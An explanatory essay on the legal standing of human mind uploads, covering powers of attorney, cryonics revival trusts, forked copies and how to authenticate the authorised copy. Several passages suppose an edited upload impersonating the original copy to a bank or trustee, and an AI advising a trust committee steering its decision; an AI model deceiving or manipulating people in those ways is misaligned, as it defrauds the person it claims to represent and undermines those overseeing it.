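Muzyka offers three models for an upload whose original is still alive. In the first, somebody pauses the upload, hides it safely and starts it after the original dies. He sees a stored copy as insurance against dying before a planned upload, though he remarks that revival goes badly for people in science fiction. Pausing would stop B from becoming different from Ada as she was when scanned. But B would be switched off throughout Ada's dementia, when she most needs someone to act for her. By the time B was started again, Ada's will would have disposed of the house, unless she had put the house in a revival trust.

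Under the second model, the law would treat an upload as an adolescent for three to five years, during which the original would have to countersign most of what it did. The upload would then become a separate adult. Muzyka wants a time limit because an upload that stayed subordinate until its original died, and then gained everything, would have a motive for murder. He also acknowledges a flaw in the scheme, which is that five years after someone uploaded a five-year-old, the upload would be a legal adult while the original was ten.

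An appointed representative takes over if the original dies during the probation, but Muzyka makes no such provision for an original who is alive and can't understand what she is signing. Ada could easily be in that position. Ada's declaration could name a substitute, preferably not the company that runs B. The model also requires Ada to supervise B, although she wrote the declaration so that B could look after things for her.

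In the third model, the upload is a separate adult from the start, like a grown descendant, with its own first name and the original's surname. It answers for its own actions and does not share the original's copyrights, patents or seats on company boards. This model would need the fewest new rules once the law accepted uploads as persons, because parents already give grown children money, houses and powers of attorney. It would not suit people who hope to live on as uploads and automatically keep their property. Muzyka also imagines uploads reproducing by copying themselves, so C, as a copy of B, might count as B's child even though B never agreed to have one.

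The table applies each status to the declaration as Ada wrote it, giving her authority to any faithful upload and to no edited copy.

| Status | Who proposes it | What the declaration would do to B | What it would do to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | Rothblatt | Once certified, B has Ada's authority without the declaration, which could still say who decides when they disagree. B might claim the right to rewrite it. | It shuts C out while C is uncertified. If C ever shared Ada's identity, C could challenge the exclusion as Ada. |
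| Supervised dependant | Muzyka, second model | It cannot let B act alone during probation, but it could name someone to countersign when Ada can't. Afterwards B is a new person. | It gives C nothing. C would need a supervisor too, and the model does not say whether that is Ada or B. |
| New person | Muzyka, third model; Alexander and colleagues, for some future AI systems | It is B's only source of authority over Ada's affairs, as it would be for a grown child. | It keeps C away from Ada's affairs but leaves C's own rights and property alone. |
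| Property | Present law on AI systems; Jurcys and colleagues, for AI twins | It gives B no power. It could tell a human agent to consult B, or tell B's owner how to use it. | It can forbid the edit only if Ada owns the copy or the company has agreed to her terms. |

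## Powers of attorney held by a copy

If the law came to treat B as a new adult person, Ada could sign a power of attorney appointing it, much as people now appoint a grown child. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) as a model for American states, and Utah and Maine are among those that have adopted it. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs lasting powers of attorney, which can cover property, personal welfare or both.

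### Who can be the agent

Under the uniform act an agent must be a "person", which means a human being, a company, a trust, a public body or "any other legal or commercial entity". That last category is unlikely to cover a program that no law recognises, though B's lawyer might argue that it does. The stricter *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires an individual aged 18 or over or, for property only, a trust corporation, which is a company qualified to act as a trustee. Even if Parliament recognised uploads as individuals, B might be too young, because it is only a few years old if its life began when the company started it. B could claim Ada's date of birth instead.

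American state legislators have recently moved to deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho and Utah have enacted statutes declaring that AI systems are not legal persons, according to *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026), an opinion article that supports these laws. By April 2026, Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill and another was advancing in Oklahoma (JD Supra, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would exclude all AI systems from the definition of "person" and declare them non-sentient. A Kentucky legislator's bill would deny AI personhood and also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

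Even if a court held that these laws did not cover a scanned human mind, B would still need some other law to make it a person.

When lawmakers address software in powers of attorney, they usually treat it as something a human agent manages. GovBuddy's *AB 2199* (2026) describes a California bill that would add authority over digital assets to the state's standard form. In its 2014 *Report to Maine Legislature*, the Maine Probate and Trust Law Advisory Commission recommended a uniform act intended to let agents and trustees "access, control, or copy" digital assets. If B counted as one of Ada's digital assets, a nephew with her power of attorney might be entitled to copy B.

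Medical decisions need a separate document in the United States, because the uniform act leaves them to other statutes. Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3077* (2026), for example, would adopt a newer uniform act covering health-care powers, treatment instructions and mental health directives. In England a lasting power can cover health care, but the agent must then be an individual, so even a trust corporation cannot serve.

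The steps that follow suppose that a legislature has made B a person.

### Signing, and when the power starts

Ada must sign the document herself, or direct someone to sign for her in her presence. An electronic signature is valid under the uniform act. She should also sign before a notary, because courts then presume the signature is genuine and banks have more reason to accept the document. An English lasting power confers no authority until it is registered, and Ada must have capacity when she signs.

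Ada signed her declaration before B existed, so she would want the power to start later. The uniform act lets her choose a future event and name someone to confirm in writing that it has happened. If the event is her own incapacity and she has named nobody, a doctor or psychologist can confirm it. The act has no such fallback for other events. If Ada wrote "once a faithful upload of me is running" and named nobody, a bank might have only B's own claim that B was faithful.

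NCCUSL prefers powers that start at once, reasoning that anyone Ada can trust to act for her later should be trustworthy enough now. In its survey of lawyers, 61% said their clients preferred an immediate power and 23% said a delayed one. But this reasoning holds only if Ada already knows her agent. At 60 she could judge her nephew but not B, an upload that did not exist yet. She would do better to sign a new power after B has been running for a while, if her mind is still sound.

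Both systems let the power continue after Ada loses capacity. Under the uniform act, it continues unless the document says otherwise, and the passage of time doesn't end it. B could therefore change gradually over many years and keep its authority, as a human agent could. Editing B doesn't automatically end its authority either, but Ada can provide that it will, because the act lets a principal decide what ends the power.

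### Selling the house and paying for B

General authority over real estate includes the authority to sell it, so B could sell the house without special wording. Riskier acts need an express grant, including making gifts, changing who will receive an insurance payout, creating or revoking a trust, and delegating the agent's own authority. Utah has adopted this list in Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024). Under English law, an agent may make reasonable gifts on customary occasions such as birthdays, or to charities the principal might have supported, but the document cannot broaden this authority.

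The uniform act also imposes some duties that Ada cannot waive. B must act in good faith, stay within its authority, follow Ada's reasonable expectations as far as it knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. B remembers everything Ada expected up to the day of the scan, which should make it a better judge of those expectations than a nephew would be, but it has no memory of what she has come to want since. Under English law, an agent must always act in the principal's best interests, so B's memories would be evidence about the right decision but could not settle it.

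B also has to pay for its servers. Unless the document provides otherwise, the uniform act entitles an agent to reasonable pay and to the expenses of acting for the principal. B might claim its running costs as an expense, but a court could treat them as personal living expenses, which a human agent may not charge to the principal. Pay for managing Ada's affairs would be easier to justify.

NCCUSL also relaxed the older rule that an agent must act solely for the principal's benefit. It did so because most agents are relatives who share property with the principal or expect to inherit it. An agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest is not liable merely for benefiting as well. If selling the house were best for Ada, B would not breach its duty just because the sale also paid its wages.

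The law controls gifts more tightly. Even an agent with authority to make gifts normally cannot give the principal's property to itself unless it is her ancestor, spouse or descendant. B is currently none of these. If a legislature treated uploads as adult descendants, as in one of Muzyka's models, it could accidentally remove this protection.

### When the agent forks

Ada's phrase "any faithful upload" might appoint several agents. Under the uniform act, each may act alone unless the document provides otherwise, so B and an unedited fork could each contract to sell the same house to a different buyer. NCCUSL warns against naming several agents even when they are human, because they may fight for control of a principal who can no longer supervise them. It recommends naming one agent, plus successors. Ada could require her copies to agree, but then they couldn't act for her when they disagreed.

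English law presumes that several agents must act together. This is risky for anyone who names a future upload today, because if agents must act jointly and one of them doesn't qualify, the whole power fails. If Ada named her upload, B, and her nephew jointly, her nephew's appointment would fail along with B's. If she let each of them act alone, only B's would fail.

Suppose Ada appoints only B, and B forks itself so that one copy can look for a care home while the other deals with house buyers. An agent normally may not pass its authority to someone else, because the principal chose that particular agent. The uniform act permits delegation only if the document expressly allows it. So if the copy dealing with buyers is a new person, it has no authority over the house without such a clause.

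It may be hard to tell which copy is the second one. If the company saves B's state, shuts B down and starts two copies from the file, both remember accepting the appointment, and neither has handed authority to the other. A court might treat both as agents, which would leave Ada with two agents when she appointed one. Treating neither as her agent would protect the house, but it would also let anyone end B's authority by secretly copying B. If one copy was never shut down, a court could call that copy the agent, but Ada's affairs would then depend on how a company moves files between computers.

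Ada can avoid some of this by writing her own rule. She might let B delegate small tasks to an unedited fork for a month, but bar any fork from selling land. The uniform act excuses an agent for a delegate's mistakes if the agent chose and supervised the delegate carefully. A fork has all of B's blind spots and is unlikely to notice B's mistakes, which weakens B's likely argument that choosing a fork was careful. None of this would help C, because somebody else made C and B delegated nothing to it.

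Brunet proposes a more limited copy called a "delegate", a short-lived partial clone that does one task and leaves a brief record for the original when it ends. A delegate that only gathered prices would resemble the advisers an agent may hire without special permission, but one that accepted an offer for the house would need authority from Ada's document.

The two systems also differ on who may choose B's replacement. The uniform act lets Ada authorise someone else to choose a successor, and she may identify that person by office, such as the senior partner of a law firm. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids giving an agent the power to choose its own substitute or successor, but Ada can name a replacement herself, to take over if, for example, B resigns or loses capacity.

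### What a bank may rely on

Banks often distrust powers of attorney. In the survey behind the uniform act, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting people to accept one, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The act therefore puts most of the risk on the principal. A bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith can rely on it even if the document is invalid, unless the bank actually knew of the problem.

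The bank has no duty to investigate. It may ask the agent to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, and it normally has seven business days to accept the document or ask for more information. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept and to pay the other side's legal costs. It may still refuse if it honestly believes that the agent lacks authority. (States can choose to apply the penalties only to the standard form.)

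These rules are risky for someone with copies. C could present B's document, claim to be B and answer every question about Ada's childhood. If the bank believed C, the rules might protect the bank and leave Ada with the loss. The threat of perjury would deter C only if a court could punish C. The bank might be able to identify the copy from technical credentials, but the uniform act does not require it to look for them.

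English law gives similar protection when an official registers a lasting power that was never valid. If the official mistakenly registered Ada's power in favour of B, a person who bought the house from B could keep it unless they knew the power was invalid. Anyone who later bought the house from that person would be protected if B's sale was completed within 12 months of registration.

### When Ada dies or somebody switches B off

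Ada's death would end B's power, although an agent who acts in good faith before learning of the death can still bind the heirs. Once B knew, it would have to stop, and Ada's executor would take over the house.

The problem is worse if scanning destroys the brain, as today's methods do. Ada's death would end the power before anyone could start B, the agent meant to use it. Delaying the date the power takes effect would not help, so a power of attorney is useful only if the original survives the scan.

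A narrow exception covers powers that secure the agent's own interest in property, such as a lender's power to sell a pledged house. The uniform act does not govern these powers, and under the general law of agency they can survive the borrower's death. B could hold one if it had lent Ada money against the house, but it would then have its own reason to sell, which Ada does not want in an agent who decides whether she stays there.

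Authority also ends if the agent dies, resigns or loses capacity. Switching a copy off overnight might be no more serious than a human agent sleeping. But if the company running it paused it for six months over an unpaid bill, the copy could not receive information or make decisions, and a bank could reasonably treat the appointment as over. The power of attorney should state how long a pause may last and whether authority returns afterwards.

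### If B is Ada

All of this assumes that B is a different person from Ada. If a court held that B was Ada, there would be no agent, and the power of attorney would serve no purpose.

Ada would also lose the protection of the duties an agent owes her. An owner doesn't have to keep records for herself, be loyal to herself or repay herself after a bad sale. If Ada had written that B must not sell the house while she lived there, B could reply that, as the owner, she was free to change her mind and had done so.

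Even the test for incapacity would become uncertain. Under the uniform act, a person is incapacitated if they cannot manage their affairs because of an impairment that persists "even with the use of technological assistance". B could argue that Ada still makes good decisions, now on a server, though NCCUSL presumably did not have uploads in mind. A power that her nephew was to hold once she lost capacity might then never take effect.

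Relatives, carers and some others may ask a court to review what an agent has done. The court must dismiss the case if the principal asks, unless the principal lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority. Suppose Ada's daughter accused the nephew of selling the house too cheaply. B could appear as Ada and have the case dismissed, even if the woman in the armchair wanted it to continue.

Ada could appoint her copy, B, as her agent just in case the law treats B as another person. The clause would take little effort to add and would be useful if a court took that view, but it could not impose an agent's duties on B if a court decided that B was Ada.

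### A tool that declares its user's intent

The rule that an agent must be a person may be avoidable. In a master's thesis on Finnish law, *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, Kauppi (2021) imagines a system that copies its user's decision-making and enters into contracts when the user is unavailable. Kauppi treats the system as a tool, so the user is the contracting party, much as a vending machine's owner is the seller of the drink.

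Kauppi concludes that Finnish law allows this unless an act requires a handwritten signature or witnesses, or cannot legally be done electronically. The exceptions include wills, powers of attorney, transfers of real estate and prenuptial agreements. Ordinary purchases are allowed, as are living wills about medical treatment, because Finnish law accepts even a spoken statement of a patient's wishes. Used as a tool in Finland, B might refuse resuscitation on Ada's behalf but could not sell her house. These limits depend on the formalities required for each document and have little to do with how serious the decision is.

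Thomas Hoffmann, who supervised the thesis, had argued earlier that a user who only sets a system's parameters has not made the decision and so has not declared any intent. Kauppi replies that the user declares it by adopting the system, which fills in the details later. He compares this to a will, which stays in force even if its author changes their mind but dies before rewriting it. The comparison is weak because people can read a will before they sign it, but Ada cannot read B's agreements before B makes them.

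In one of Kauppi's examples of this unpredictability, a system notices an unpaid rent bill and takes out an expensive loan to cover it, unaware that the user has agreed to renovate the landlord's summer cottage instead of paying. He wants strict limits on the kind and size of decisions such a system can make, and a duty on its provider to explain the risks. Ada faces another difficulty, because the statute that keeps a power of attorney in force through dementia has no equivalent for a tool that merely expresses its user's intent.

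### Digital twins that act for living people

Simpler replicas, called twins, already answer questions for the people they imitate. Bonagiri and colleagues use an invented designer, Maya, to describe four gaps that could arise when a twin also acts for someone. Maya's colleagues may not know whether a message came from her, her twin or her using the twin (the source gap). The twin may stay within a broad permission but do something she would not have approved in the circumstances (the authorisation gap). People may take its tone or judgment as hers (the interpretation gap). When something goes wrong, Maya, her employer and the twin's provider may each blame the others (the liability gap).

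Power of attorney law already deals with much of the authorisation gap, through express grants of authority and the agent's duty to follow the principal's expectations. Bonagiri and colleagues want similar limits for twins, so that permission to draft emails would not include permission to accept contracts. They also want a twin's output labelled and its actions logged. The interpretation gap is less familiar to lawyers, because nobody takes a nephew's manner for that of the aunt he represents. People might take B's manner for the principal's, and they could be right.

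Even with labels and logs, someone must be able to pay for mistakes. An agent who violates the uniform act must restore the value of the principal's property, so Ada needs an agent with assets. For now, she could appoint her nephew or a trust company, with instructions to consult B. The agent would sign the documents and be responsible for the results, and B would tell the agent what Ada had expected when she was scanned. If the agent ignored B, a relative, a carer or the bank would have to take the matter to court, because B could not do so itself.

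## Trusts that wait for a revived or copied person

Ada's death would end any power of attorney she had signed, but a trust would continue, because the trustee already owns the property and must keep managing it for the beneficiaries. Biostasis' *Bootstrap Personhood* (2013), a column for people who plan to be frozen at death, compares its readers with the crusaders, who were among the earliest users of trusts in England. Nobody at home could be sure whether a crusader was alive, so he left his property with someone he trusted, to hold for his family and for himself if he returned.

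Cryonics means freezing a body or head at death in the hope of later revival, and a revival trust holds the person's money until then. Cryonics organisations have frozen about 500 people and revived none, and all are legally dead. Of the documents people already sign, the revival trust is the most similar to Ada's declaration, because the person who sets it up has to describe in advance a claimant who may remember being them.

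Mohammed (2024), in *Rest in Freeze*, searched a legal database and found no American statute on cryonics. *Frozen Fortunes* (Howard, 2024) reports that no court had tested a revival trust as of March 2024. Lawyers therefore adapt ordinary trust law and hope that judges will accept the result.

### Funding, and how long the money can wait

Mark House, an Arizona estate lawyer, works with Alcor, one of the largest cryonics organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) reports his estimate that he had advised about 100 clients on these trusts by July 2024. He asks for at least $500,000 in each trust so that fees do not drain the fund. A few years earlier, when he had handled about 30 of them, he charged $5,000 to set one up and had designed a pooled version for people with as little as $25,000, according to Hongoltz-Hetling's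 *Meet the people who want to live — & keep their wealth — forever*. Alcor has its own model trust, also with a $500,000 minimum. Its *Asset Preservation Trust* page offers the text only to members and associate members who ask for it, so outsiders cannot readily see how the trust defines a revived person.

House told Hongoltz-Hetling that he expected a return of about 7% a year, perhaps for 200 years. At that rate, $500,000 would grow to roughly $376 billion. Management fees of 1.5% a year, the top of the range he gave, would reduce this to about $22 billion, which at 3% inflation would be worth about $60 million in today's money, before tax. Even that amount would give a descendant a strong financial motive to argue that the person will not be revived.

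John Dedon, a Virginia lawyer who has drafted several of these trusts, suggests putting in some of the money during the client's lifetime, so that the client can see how the people in charge work together and teach them what the trust is for. Ada could go further and transfer her house at 60, keeping the right to live there for life. If B and C later demanded a sale, the trustee would follow the terms of the trust and could ignore them both. But she might have trouble finding a trustee for the house. Biostasis' *Fourth Asset Preservation Group meeting* (2010) reports that Ralph Merkle, who was developing a trust of this kind for himself and his wife, got the investment company Vanguard to agree to take over as trustee for shares but not for real estate.

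The law also limits how long a trust may last. Under the old rule against perpetuities, who gets the property must be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. The rule was meant to stop the dead from tying up property for generations. Many states now set a limit of 90 to 100 years instead. Arizona allows 500 years and Florida 1,000, partly because states compete for trust business. *These Billionaires Want to Disrupt Death* (Thomhave, 2024) reports that a Republican state attorney general called Arizona's limit "likely unconstitutional", so it may not survive a challenge.

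Ada needs these long periods less than a frozen client does. If she expects her upload within a few decades, she could work within the old rule by requiring a final decision no later than 21 years after her nephew's death.

### Someone has to benefit meanwhile

A trust normally needs a beneficiary, because somebody must be able to take a careless trustee to court. Levenberg (2011), in *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*, explains that this requirement is awkward for cryonics because a frozen person is legally dead, and a dead person cannot be a beneficiary.

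Levenberg's favourite solution borrows from *Davis v. Davis*, a divorce case about frozen embryos. The Tennessee Supreme Court put the embryos in a category between persons and property because they had the potential for human life. A court could give a frozen adult the same status, which would allow the adult to be the trust's sole beneficiary and a guardian to defend the trust. Levenberg doubts that judges would go so far for a technique that has never worked.

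He thinks they are more likely to treat the revived person like a child not yet conceived. People can leave money to grandchildren who may never exist, and if someone challenges the trust, a court appoints a representative to protect their interests. The challenger would have to prove that revival is impossible. But a person who may never exist cannot be the only beneficiary, so a living person must also have a share.

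A more modest design gives the revived person no rights during the wait. The trust supports descendants or a charity, and if the settlor is revived, it ends and the settlor gets the money. Levenberg argues that nobody could challenge this condition before the settlor was revived and, more speculatively, that a society able to revive the dead would respect their foresight.

Some places allow a trust with a purpose but no beneficiary. The law professor Thomas Simmons proposes using one to hold title to a client's frozen body, sue the cryonics company if necessary, and support the client after revival. An "enforcer" would monitor the trustee in place of a beneficiary. According to a 2020 Jotwell review of his article, Simmons considers South Dakota and the Cayman Islands the best places for such a trust. Greenleaf Trust, a wealth management firm, noted in 2018 that it could run for only 21 years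 in Michigan.

Dedon prefers to give descendants something, such as the use of a beach house or capped payments for health and education, which they would lose if they challenged the trust. Some states, including Florida, do not enforce such forfeiture clauses in wills. Under the Alcor model trust, as its designers described it in 2010, Alcor would receive perhaps 1% of the fund each year, which would also entitle it to sue a bad trustee.

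Relatives sometimes resist. *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract*, from the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes an Iowa man who had paid a company to freeze his head. His siblings buried him without telling the company, then asked for the money back. The company sued for permission to dig him up and won. Because the ruling concerned a body, we can't infer from it how a judge would rule on a fortune held in trust.

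### House and Hoyt on who comes back

House regards the revived person as legally someone else, partly because he says people cannot be beneficiaries of their own trusts. That is too broad, since many Americans set up trusts that benefit them while they are alive. The real obstacle is that the client has died. Treating the revived client as a new person avoids naming a dead beneficiary. It also avoids canceling a death certificate, which House thinks would make the law less clear.

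In House's trusts the revived person is the only beneficiary, so during the wait the trustee answers only to whoever the document appoints. On Levenberg's account, that could make the trust invalid. House might reply that the Uniform Trust Code, a model law on which Arizona based its own, accepts a beneficiary who can be identified "now or in the future". A court would have to decide whether this covers somebody who may never exist.

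Peggy Hoyt, an estate planner in Florida, believes that the revived person is the same person. If she is right, a trust for the client alone would have a beneficiary who is dead when it takes effect. She therefore often has the trust pay family members or the cryonics facility during the wait. Their interests keep the trust valid whether or not the client is revived, and including the facility or a charity protects it if the family dies out. House dislikes this arrangement because the other beneficiaries have a reason to drain the fund. In some circumstances they can also ask a court to end the trust, although Biostasis' *Legal Protection of Cryonics Patients, Part 2* notes that the judge would have to consider the frozen person's possible future interest.

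The IRS has not said whether it would treat a revived person as the old taxpayer or a new one, and the tax is uncertain either way. Howard warns that if the client returns as a new person, the payout might trigger a heavy tax on gifts that skip a generation. Knutson reports in *To Freeze Yourself at Death, There's an Estate Planning Trust for That* that the estate planner Kim Kamin sees a risk of double taxation, at preservation and again at revival.

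House's approach is more useful for a copy because B could collect as a new person who fits a description, without a judge having to find that B is Ada. Hoyt's view, taken strictly, would make the payout depend on being numerically identical to Ada, which at most one of B and C can be. In practice, Hoyt avoids much of this difficulty by requiring clients to write down what they mean by revival.

### What clients count as revival

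Hoyt's clients differ widely on what would count as their return. Some would accept only coming back as the person they are today, with their memory intact. Others would be content with a human clone, and some say they would not need a body if their brain had been uploaded to a computer. An ordinary clone would be a baby with the client's genes and none of their memories, so one client might accept a claimant whom another would not regard as the same person. A retired bank officer told Thomhave that he had seen a trust meant to protect the client's "bionic analog version", an artificial body containing a digital copy of the client's mind.

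*Functions of a Trust Protector During Biostasis* (Dedon, 2006) defines a revived person as one who is functional and able to live independently. This works as a test of recovery when everyone knows whose body is being revived, but it would not distinguish B from C, or either of them from any other healthy person.

Cryonicists have also suggested tests of identity. A working list of hazards compiled by Idun, in *Options for Safe, Secure and Legal Asset Preservation for Post-Resuscitation Access*, proposes asking whether the revived person has certain memories, or whether people who knew the client or an expert panel recognise them. After two centuries only the panel would be left, and it is unclear how it could verify a copy.

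The same list recommends forbidding any revival attempt that would rule out later attempts. This seems prudent for a frozen body, but the clause would forbid uploading altogether if scanning destroys the brain. If scanning leaves the brain intact, a company could start an upload in 2100 and doctors could revive the body in 2150. The trustee would then have two claimants, even though nobody had forked or edited the upload.

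### The trust protector

House names a trust protector to decide whether revival has happened. A protector is someone other than a trustee who can amend a trust or settle specified questions under it. Dedon says the trustee should not make this decision, because the fund needs a large institution that can invest for a century, such as a bank, and a bank does not want to inspect a cryonics facility or judge whether a client has been revived. He would appoint a law firm as protector, because a firm can outlive any one lawyer.

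The protector can have very wide powers, which may include replacing the trustee, moving the trust to a state with more favorable laws, moving the body to another facility and perhaps rewriting the trust. Dedon therefore wants limits, such as a rule that payments may go only to descendants or to certain kinds of charity. House has worked with Alcor on committees that would take over when the original protector dies, with new members appointed at intervals.

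There is some precedent for letting a named person decide disputed cases. In *Re Tuck's Settlement Trusts* (1977), the English Court of Appeal upheld a trust that paid a baronet only if he had an "approved wife", one of Jewish blood and faith, and sent doubtful cases to a chief rabbi. The judges upheld it for different reasons, so the case does not prove that naming someone to decide makes every vague definition valid. It does suggest that Ada should define "faithful" as well as she can and say who decides the hard cases.

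Whoever makes the decision must also have no stake in it. Under the 2010 plan for the model trust, Alcor would identify the revived person but would also receive a yearly payment until it did so. The trust that pays for storing Alcor's patients similarly lets Alcor judge when the time for repair and revival has come. Idun's list proposes a bonus for the trustee and the facility on revival, to discourage delay. With a copy, a company might rush out a poor upload to collect the bonus. An AI that advises the committee could also steer its decision.

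### Returning control in stages

Dedon expects revival to take weeks or months. During that time the protector decides how much autonomy to return to the client, in consultation with the facility and the trustee. Once the client is living independently, they may end the trust or leave the trustee in charge of the investments until they feel ready. The protector also has a say in when the client takes full control.

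Gradual payment would also be useful for an upload, even though an upload would not need time to recover physically. Ada's trust could pay B's running costs at first, then the income from the fund, and the capital only after a year of checks. If C had passed itself off as B, the protector would have time to discover the edit before C spent everything. Ada should limit this period, because otherwise a cautious protector could keep B on an allowance for ever, and B might have no legal right to complain.

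A trustee who accepts B as the rightful beneficiary still cannot transfer the house to B while the law treats B as an object. *Bootstrap Personhood* proposes that the client set up a company during life, as a legal "avatar", and give its shares to a non-profit organisation. The company is the trust's beneficiary while the client is frozen. If the client returns as an upload without legal status, the organisation must run the company on the upload's instructions, under by-laws that nobody can alter. The organisation's members would have a reason to comply because they would be relying on the same arrangement themselves.

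By the column's own account, writing the same control into the trust might be simpler, and the improvement may be mostly semantic. If Ada were forked, the company's documents would also need a rule about which copy gives the instructions, so using a company would not solve her problem.

### If nobody comes back

Dedon would have the trust pay named descendants or charities if fire destroyed the storage site or scientists concluded that nobody can revive a frozen head. Victoria Haneman, a law professor who studies revival trusts, told Bloomberg Government that a court would review the trust if revival proved impossible, and that the document should therefore specify where the money goes. But somebody has to decide that revival is impossible, and a protector who still hoped for it could keep delaying that decision. Kamin recommends a fixed end date, which avoids a dispute over whether revival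 is still possible.

Naming "my heirs" as a revival trust's beneficiaries at a distant date may be a mistake. Greenleaf Trust's *Cryogenics and Revival Trusts* (2024) points out that after 1,000 years there could be thousands of heirs, each entitled to a trivial sum.

Failure is harder to recognise for an upload, because the company could shut B down but keep the file, and someone might start it again in fifty years. Ada could provide that the trust ends if no eligible copy has run for ten years in a row. Whoever receives the money then would benefit if B stayed off, so the recipient should not be the company that runs B or a nephew with access to the backups. Idun's list similarly notes that a frozen client's heirs may come to need the money, whereas a large charity probably cares more about its reputation.

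### When B and C both fit the description

Suppose Ada dies and her trust must pay "me, once I am running as an upload with my memories intact". Both B and C fit that description, because the edit to C changed its appetite for risk but not its memories. Ada's declaration bans edited copies, but she forgot to repeat the ban in the trust.

Dedon's advice for married couples offers two options that could also apply to copies. A couple can share one trust that ends when the first of them is revived, or have separate trusts, so that money is kept for both. If Ada's trust ended at the first revival, the first copy to satisfy the protector would take everything. C's backers would hurry, while B might still be waiting for the results of its checks.

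Separate trusts suit a couple, who know there are two of them, but Ada cannot know how many copies to provide for. She could leave an equal share to each copy that qualifies. When a gift goes to a group, such as "my grandchildren", courts commonly stop admitting new members once the first member can claim a share, so forks made after that would get nothing. But C already exists and would take half. Anyone who expected Ada to die soon could also fork a copy several times and claim several shares.

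Wills that divide money by branches of a family suggest a better rule. Under these wills, a grandchild usually inherits nothing while the parent through whom they would inherit is alive. Ada could similarly let a fork inherit only if the copy it came from has stopped running for good. C would then get nothing while B was running. This would give C's backers a motive to stop B, so Ada would need to disqualify any copy whose backers did so.

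If Ada wrote none of this, the trustee would probably ask a court for directions. When a gift to one person seems to fit two, judges can look at outside evidence of whom the giver meant, and Ada's declaration would be strong evidence for B. Two documents can also contradict each other. The baseball player Ted Williams asked in his will to be cremated, but two of his children produced a note, apparently signed by all three, agreeing to be frozen. His elder daughter challenged it but eventually settled for money, and his head is still stored in Arizona. Ada's trust should therefore state that the declaration's definitions apply.

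If the judge could not tell which copy Ada meant, the gift might fail, and the money would go to whoever was next in line. That person would gain from the confusion and could create it by paying for a second copy as convincing as the first.

### A protector who reads the words differently

Suppose Ada dies before anyone starts an upload, and her scan sits in storage for 150 years. By then people may adjust their moods and tastes as casually as they now drink coffee. A committee that nobody from Ada's time has met starts two copies and applies her rule against edited copies. Its members believe in good faith that a small change in appetite for risk is not an edit, so they pay C. A different committee might think that only a repaired body counts as survival and refuse to pay either copy.

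B could go to court if the law let it sue. But judges usually ask whether someone in the protector's position acted honestly and within their powers, and they might not substitute their own reading of "edited". If the committee could also amend the trust, it could change the definition instead of relying on a strained interpretation.

Ada could forbid changes to the definition and attach examples of what she means by an edit, but very rigid terms cause problems over such a long period. House warns that nothing in a document meant to last for centuries can be static. Haneman objects in *Climate Conscious Advocacy* (2024) that perpetual trusts fix one person's preferences under present conditions and make no allowance for change. Living people tend to respond by loosening the terms. According to a Jotwell review of an essay by the legal historian Lawrence Friedman, people would tolerate outdated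 restrictions in perpetual private trusts no better than they tolerate them in old charities.

She could specify in the trust what matters to her, for instance that the copy comes from her scan of 3 March and that nobody has deliberately changed its values, and let the committee choose the technical tests. The trust could also require the committee to give written reasons and allow a rejected copy to appeal to a second panel. A distant committee could still misunderstand her, but these rules would make the misunderstanding easier to detect.

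A shorter wait would help more. House's clients may be frozen for centuries, so they have to rely on strangers. Ada expects B within her lifetime, so she could choose a protector who has known her for years, introduce them to B and, while she can still be asked, have them record whether B is the copy she meant.

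## Naming the authorised copy and proving which one it is

A protector who has met B can recognise it once, at a meeting arranged for the purpose. Ada's AI agent has to recognise B every time a message arrives in B's name, and C can send messages too. The declaration must therefore describe its holder in terms the AI agent can check.

Ada could name the copy by how it was made, an entry in a register, possession of a key, success in a test, or the decision of a court or another judge she trusts. Each method must work despite a problem that banks have never had with human customers.

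### Why B and C know the same passwords

People usually prove who they are with something they have (a card), something they know (a password) or something they are (a fingerprint). *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin*, an essay on how a frozen person might keep a digital fortune, argues that all three fail for somebody in storage. Even if the owner has memorised the secret key to the money, anyone able to revive a brain can probably scan it and read the key. Hiding pieces of the key around the world does not help, because the scan reveals the hiding places.

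Forks don't have to steal Ada's secrets, because B and C both remember her password and the name of her first teacher. A fingerprint can distinguish Ada from both of them, because she has a body, but it cannot distinguish B from C.

B's memories since the fork are its own, so Ada's nephew could give B a new password that C has never heard. This works until somebody forks B again, because the new fork will know the password too, along with any other secret B keeps in its mind.

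Ada needs something that isn't copied when B is, such as a private key locked in a chip outside B's stored file. A private key is a long secret number used to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with a matching public key. For each instruction, the AI agent would send a random number it had never used before. The chip would sign the number and the instruction together, and the AI agent would check the signature. C could not reuse an old signature, because it would be for a different number. A new fork of B would remember using the chip but would have no access to it.

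The AI agent can check the signature easily, since banks and websites already use signatures like these. The arrangement fails if the chip breaks, or if somebody connects the wrong copy to it. The company that runs B probably also houses the chip, so Ada would be relying on the company's honesty. A signature also cannot prove that the chip originally went to the right copy.

### Describing B by its history

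Ada could grant authority to the program that a named company starts from her scan of 3 March. To apply this description, the AI agent needs a signed log of the scan, the start, and every later save, move and restart. The log can include a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Altering the file changes its hash, so a matching hash would show that the company started the right file. But the program's file changes as soon as the program runs, so a year later the AI agent can identify the program only from the log. Somebody must keep that log for decades and pay an outsider to inspect it.

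C comes from the same scan, so its ancestry does not rule it out. Only a record of the edit would do that, and anyone who edited a copy in secret would leave the edit out of the log. Examining C might not reveal the edit either. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats it as an open question whether anyone can work out a mind's origins from its design or actions.

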